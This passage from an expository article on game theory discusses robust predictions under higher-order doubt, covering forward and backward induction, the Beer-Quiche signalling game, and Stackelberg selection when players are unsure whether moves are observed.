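Their own counterexample answers the first question if we accept an artificial rule. The rule predicts only a for player 2 whenever the payoffs in the first two levels of her list are within 0.5 of the example, and it follows backward rationalizability in all other models. It is sharper than backward rationalizability because it drops d, and it is also robust. A sequence that converges to a model inside the region eventually stays inside it, where the prediction is always a. If the limit lies outside the region, everything the rule predicts along the sequence is backward rationalizable, so it is also backward rationalizable in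 the limit, where the rule allows it.

No sharper prediction for player 2 is possible in this benchmark, at least within backward rationalizability. A nearby player 2 who assigns probability 1/m to state 2 can only reply a, so a robust rule must include a in the limit.

Forward induction gives the same answer. Only state 2 can explain A1, so Player 2 replies a even if she was initially certain of state 1. But near x = 2 in the original three-move game, small disagreements widen the forward-induction prediction, while backward induction still predicts D1. A rule that gives the sharpest robust prediction in both games would have to resemble forward induction in one and backward induction in the other. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin conjecture that if a robust rule that always allows unique selection exists, it must combine elements of both. The patched rule shows that improvement is possible, but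 it doesn't describe a way of reasoning that players could follow from game to game.

### How close is close enough?

The selections in Theorem 1 depend on a permissive idea of closeness. Each player's list still contains a state in which L yields 4 against every reply, however far we extend the chain that starts with Vera. In the original game, L yields 0 against r, so the two states differ by 4 in that payoff alone. Extending the chain moves this difference to a higher level but does not make it smaller.

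Several economists have proposed stricter standards for when belief hierarchies count as close. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006) count two types as close only if they behave similarly in every game, allowing for choices that are slightly worse than the best. Chen, Di Tillio, Faingold and Xiong (2010) study a standard that requires beliefs to be similar to the same degree at every order. If we apply the second standard to state spaces, the selections in the coordination game disappear. Suppose every payoff at every level is off by less than 0.5. Then L and ℓ are still best responses to each other in every state that anyone considers, and so are R and r, so all four choices survive forward induction for every player.

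This objection casts doubt only on the selection theorem and doesn't affect the main comparison between forward and backward induction. The state spaces in the leading example are close at every level, so forward induction fails even the stricter test. Backward induction passes the permissive test, so it also passes any test that admits fewer nearby models.

The best argument for the permissive standard is that an analyst can't get evidence about every level of a player's views. The analyst might learn what a player considers possible, and perhaps what she thinks others consider possible, but no finite set of questions can cover every level. If predictions depend on the levels that remain unknown, the analyst can't dismiss them just because they are remote. Results by Gossner and Veiel for one-move games suggest why the analyst can't just choose a cutoff. In a finite game, a player with m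 actions can lose actions in at most m − 1 rounds of elimination, but there is no general limit on how many rounds may pass before the next loss, so a player with two actions may keep both for a million rounds and then lose one.

That argument justifies caution about ruling out remote views, but it doesn't make them plausible. In the chain, Yves's choice depends on what he thinks Xenia thinks Walt thinks about Vera, who believes in a state that none of the others themselves consider possible. An analyst with reason to think that people draw their views from the same public information may reasonably exclude such a chain. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin also cite research in which similar jumps disappear if players depart slightly from perfect rationality or from common belief in it.

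Other economists have used these jumps to select one of several possible outcomes. In the theory of global games, which began with Carlsson and van Damme (1993), small differences in private information make the selection. Morris and Shin (1998) used this to explain currency crises, in which traders attack a currency if they expect others to attack. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin suggest that their theorem could support a dynamic version of this theory, in which players receive outside information only at the start and learn the rest from each other's moves.

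A stricter standard for probabilities alone would not prevent selection in dynamic games, as the three-move game with a rich state space showed. The standard would also have to restrict which states players consider possible.

Whether a prediction counts as robust also depends on the test. In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2025) study an analyst who can approximate each player's belief hierarchy but doesn't know how the players' information is correlated. They call an equilibrium robust if every nearby game has an equilibrium close to it. Upper hemicontinuity instead requires that nearby models allow nothing the benchmark excludes. The chain in the coordination game doesn't violate upper hemicontinuity, since forward induction already allowed L and ℓ. But the chain eliminates R and r, so they would fail a test that requires a prediction to survive in every nearby model.

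## Relaxing one assumption at a time: private information and observed moves

In the coordination game with an outside option, adding the value ω = 4 narrowed the robust prediction to one strategy for each player, but that value had no economic meaning. Wang applies the same method to two common assumptions in economics: that private information really is private, and that players who choose at the same time can't see each other's choices. In both cases, the analyst keeps the payoffs unchanged and adds only states in which the assumption fails. All the players know that these states are possible, but in the benchmark they start with common belief that the assumption holds.

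### Beer or quiche

Cho and Kreps introduced the first game in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). A sender is either a wimp or surly, and only he knows which. He chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. A receiver sees his choice and decides whether to duel him. Wimps prefer quiche and surly senders prefer beer. The sender gets 1 for having his preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a duel. The receiver gets 1 for dueling a wimp or for not dueling a surly sender. Each cell shows the sender's payoff first.

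| Sender and breakfast | Duel | No duel |
|---|---|---|
| Wimp, quiche | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Wimp, beer | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Surly, quiche | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Surly, beer | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose the receiver initially believes the sender is a wimp with probability 0.1. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, describes two equilibria in which both kinds of sender have the same breakfast. Either both have beer and the receiver fights only someone who has quiche, or both have quiche and she fights only someone who has beer. Cho and Kreps's Intuitive Criterion rejects the quiche equilibrium. A wimp gets 3 there and could get at most 2 from beer, so the receiver should attribute beer to a surly sender and not fight him. A surly sender would then switch to beer and get 3 instead of 2.

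This argument assumes that the players all expect the same equilibrium and interpret any departure from it in light of that expectation. Wolitzky also reports the Stiglitz critique. The criterion treats a departure as if the sender had made a speech explaining it, but if players can make such speeches, the model should include them.

Without a shared expectation, much less follows. A surly sender may have quiche if he expects a duel only after beer, because quiche then gives him 2 and beer gives him 1. A wimp may have beer if he expects a duel only after quiche. Weak rationalizability therefore allows either breakfast for either sender, and it rules out only one plan for the receiver, which is to duel after both breakfasts. Forward and backward induction exclude nothing more, since either sender could sensibly choose either breakfast.

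### If the receiver might already know

Wang replaces the two original states with four. The sender is a wimp or surly, and the receiver either knows which or doesn't. A sender knows his own type but not whether the receiver knows it. The new states lead to a chain of reasoning:

1. A wimp who is certain that the receiver knows his type expects a duel in any case, so he has quiche and gets 1 instead of 0. A surly sender who is certain that she knows his type expects no duel and has beer.
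2. An uninformed receiver who expects to face these senders takes quiche as the sign of a wimp and beer as the sign of a surly sender. She fights only after quiche.
3. A wimp who is certain of facing this receiver has beer, which gives him 2 instead of 1. A surly sender has beer too.
4. An uninformed receiver who expects beer from both learns nothing from it. She still gives the wimp a probability of 0.1, so she doesn't fight. If she also gives a tiny probability to a wimp who thinks she knows his type, she fights after quiche.

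We can repeat the last two steps indefinitely. Each repetition moves the possibility that the receiver knows the sender's type to a higher order of belief, and we can let the tiny probability shrink to zero. The players' beliefs then approach common belief that the sender's type is private, yet both types of sender still choose beer.

No similar chain leads a surly sender to have quiche. He would have to expect a duel after beer but not after quiche, and an uninformed receiver would respond that way only if she already associated quiche with surly senders. An informed receiver gives him no reason to start having quiche, because she never fights a surly sender and he prefers beer.

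The sharpest robust prediction depends on the initial probability of a wimp, written ρ:

| What everyone knows | Wimp | Surly sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know his type; ρ below ½ | Beer or quiche | Beer or quiche | Any plan except always fighting |
| She might know his type; ρ below ½ | Beer | Beer | Fights only after quiche |
| She doesn't know his type; ρ above ½ | Beer or quiche | Beer or quiche | Any plan except never fighting |
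| She might know his type; ρ above ½ | Beer or quiche | Beer | Fights after quiche, and may fight after beer |

The rows with no doubt show what weak rationalizability allows. With ρ = 0.6, a receiver who expects everyone to choose beer gets 0.6 on average from fighting and 0.4 from not fighting, so she fights. A wimp who foresees this chooses quiche. But if she expects wimps to choose quiche, she doesn't fight after beer, and a wimp who foresees that chooses beer. So the wimp could choose either breakfast. When ρ is below one half, the predicted outcome is the one the Intuitive Criterion selects, but the argument doesn't need the players to share an expectation about the equilibrium.

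Denti (2021), whose work Wolitzky summarises, reached a similar result by relaxing a different assumption, that the receiver can see the breakfast without any loss of payoff. If everyone had quiche, she wouldn't accept even a small loss to watch for beer. Surly senders could then have beer without risking a duel, so the quiche equilibrium fails. As the loss from watching shrinks to zero, the probability that a wimp has beer rises to one.

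### When is the prediction typically unique?

Wang's Proposition 8 extends the analysis to any finite signalling game, in which an informed sender chooses a message and a receiver responds. It assumes that

- the receiver is never indifferent between two responses to the same message from the same type of sender, and no type of sender gets equal payoffs from two outcomes that follow different messages;
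- for each message, some type of sender would strictly prefer to send it if the receiver knew his type and responded optimally.

Under these conditions, if the receiver might know the sender's type, having a single weakly rationalizable strategy is generic in Weinstein and Yildiz's sense. The analyst's own model can still allow more than one prediction, as it does in Beer-Quiche with ρ = 0.6.

The condition on messages is weaker than richness, which requires each message to be dominant for some type. The wimp would have quiche if the receiver knew his type, even though quiche isn't dominant for him. In Wang's proof, the weaker condition lets the receiver give every message a small initial probability, so that no message has to surprise her. The condition would fail if the menu also included porridge and every sender liked it less than any other outcome. No rational sender would have porridge,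 so an uninformed receiver who saw it could believe anything about his type. Both of her replies would then survive under every belief hierarchy, and her complete strategy would never be unique.

### When someone might see the other's choice

Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, study doubt about whether a game is simultaneous. The payoffs are common knowledge, but there are three possible states. In the first, neither player sees the other's choice. In the second, player 1 sees player 2's choice before responding, and in the third, player 2 sees player 1's. Each player knows beforehand whether she will see the other's choice, but if she won't, she doesn't know whether the other will see hers.

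In the attack game with θ = 0.4, both actions are rationalizable when everyone knows that neither choice is visible. But a player who is certain that the other will see her choice attacks, because the other will then attack as well and each will get 0.4 instead of 0. Attacking is her Stackelberg action, the action she would choose if she moved first and the other player saw it. (The term comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.)

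Now suppose neither player sees the other's choice, but player 2 thinks that player 1 expects to be seen. Player 2 then expects an attack and attacks too. A player 1 who believes this about player 2 also attacks, even if she is certain that he won't see her choice. The same reasoning applies through any number of orders of belief, so attacking is the only robust prediction. No such chain of reasoning can start with a player not attacking, since neither player would choose that if the other were watching.

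Doubt about payoffs, by contrast, could select either action in this game under the same permissive standard of closeness.

They prove that doubt about observation selects a single outcome whenever the two players' Stackelberg actions are best replies to each other. This covers coordination games with a single efficient equilibrium and also some games of pure conflict. In the following game, with numbers adapted from their example, player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins:

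| Player 1's winnings | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 100 | −1 | −2 |
| **M** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **D** | −3 | −1 | 2 |

Every choice is rationalizable, because U is best against L, L against D, D against R, and R against U, while M and C are best against each other. Player 1 would choose M if player 2 could see her choice, because M guarantees her at least 0. Player 2 would choose C for the same reason if player 1 could see that choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recommended these cautious choices as protection against a leak. Here the reasoning still leads to M and C when both players are certain that there will be no leak, and certain of each other's certainty up to any finite order, as long as they doubt it at some higher order.

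### When the players want different outcomes

Suppose two firms choose a technical standard at the same time and profit only if they choose the same one. Each payoff pair lists Firm 1's profit first.

| | Firm 2 chooses X | Firm 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 chooses X** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

A firm that sees its rival's choice copies it, so firm 1's Stackelberg action is X and firm 2's is Y. If either firm might see the other's choice, one chain starts with firm 1 choosing X and another with firm 2 choosing Y. In each chain, the other firm's best reply is to match. Each firm can therefore end up choosing its own Stackelberg action or the best reply to its rival's. Each firm has only these two actions in this game, so doubt about whether choices are observed rules out neither of them.

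It does exclude a third standard, Z, that would give each firm 1 if both chose it. A firm that expects its rival to see its choice prefers its own Stackelberg action, and one that expects an uninformed rival to choose X or Y has no reason to choose Z. But under a rich state space, some payoff state would make Z dominant and start a chain. Penta and Zuazo-Garin note that modest doubts about payoffs wouldn't have this effect. If everyone knows that both firms prefer more money to less, uncertainty about how much they value each extra dollar doesn't change their Stackelberg actions.

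The prediction becomes much sharper if firm 2 is the only possible second mover, for example because everyone knows that firm 1 has to commit itself first. The chain that began with Y disappears, and both firms choose X:

| Whose choice might the rival see? | Choices left for firm 1 | Choices left for firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| Either firm's | X, Y | X, Y |
| Only firm 1's | X | X |
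| Only firm 2's | Y | Y |

Firm 1 thus gets the advantage of moving first even when firm 2 sees nothing. In textbook game theory, this advantage comes only from being observed, but experiments suggest that timing alone also matters. In a game of this kind, Cooper and colleagues (1993) found that 62% of row players and 65% of column players chose the action for their own preferred equilibrium when they moved simultaneously. When the row player moved first, still unseen, the figures were 88% and 30%. With random pairing, the share of pairs reaching the row player's preferred equilibrium would rise from about 22% to 62%. These results fit the prediction but don't show that people reason through long chains of beliefs. People may just treat the first mover's preference as a natural way to coordinate, and Penta and Zuazo-Garin offer their theory only as an "as if" model.

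Bagwell (1995) argued that the first mover's advantage is fragile. In his model, the second mover sees a noisy signal of the first mover's action, and any action can produce any signal. Penta and Zuazo-Garin instead include a state in which she sees the action exactly. Van Damme and Hurkens later found another equilibrium of Bagwell's model in which the advantage returns as the noise vanishes.

### How far the Stackelberg prediction extends

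Wang allows for partial observation. For example, firm 2 might learn whether firm 1 chose X but be unable to tell Y from Z. The one-sided result still holds, because firm 1 can get 4 by choosing X and letting firm 2 see it. In general, if each player's Stackelberg action might be identifiable, the sharpest robust prediction for each player consists of that action and the best reply to the opponent's Stackelberg action. Rationalizable strategies are no longer typically unique, since if firm 2 learns only that firm 1 did not choose X, it may have reason to reply with either Y or Z.

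These results require both players to prefer every equilibrium to every other outcome and to be indifferent among the other outcomes. To see what can go wrong, suppose that Z gives each firm 3 if both choose it, and that firm 1 gets 1.5 from choosing Z when firm 2 chooses Y. If firm 1 thinks there is an even chance that firm 2 will see its choice, and otherwise expects Y, it gets 2 on average from X or Y and 2.25 from Z. So Z can start a chain although it is neither firm's Stackelberg action. (Penta and Zuazo-Garin make this point with 1 in place of 1.5, but at 1 there is no probability for which Z is strictly best.)

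### Why this kind of doubt narrows the prediction

In the leading example of persistent disagreement, doubt widened the forward-induction prediction because player 2 lost her explanation of A1. In Wang's applications, everyone knows the enlarged set of states and only initial beliefs vary, so a surprised player still has every explanation she had in the benchmark.

Wang starts from weak rationalizability, which is robust to such changes in beliefs, so models close enough to the benchmark allow no strategies that the benchmark rules out. The analyst can then discard strategies that no chain of reasoning singles out, as long as some remaining strategy is rationalizable in every nearby model.

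As in the coordination game, the result depends on which states the analyst adds. Suppose everyone also considers it possible that a surly sender prefers quiche, though in the benchmark they initially give this probability zero. With ρ = 0.1, consider a nearby receiver who expects ordinary senders to have beer but gives a tiny probability to facing a surly quiche-lover who thinks she knows his type. If she sees quiche, she attributes it to this quiche-lover and doesn't fight. She doesn't fight after beer either, since it probably comes from a surly sender. A wimp who is certain of facing this receiver has quiche and gets 3 instead of 2, so the analyst can no longer robustly predict that wimps have beer.
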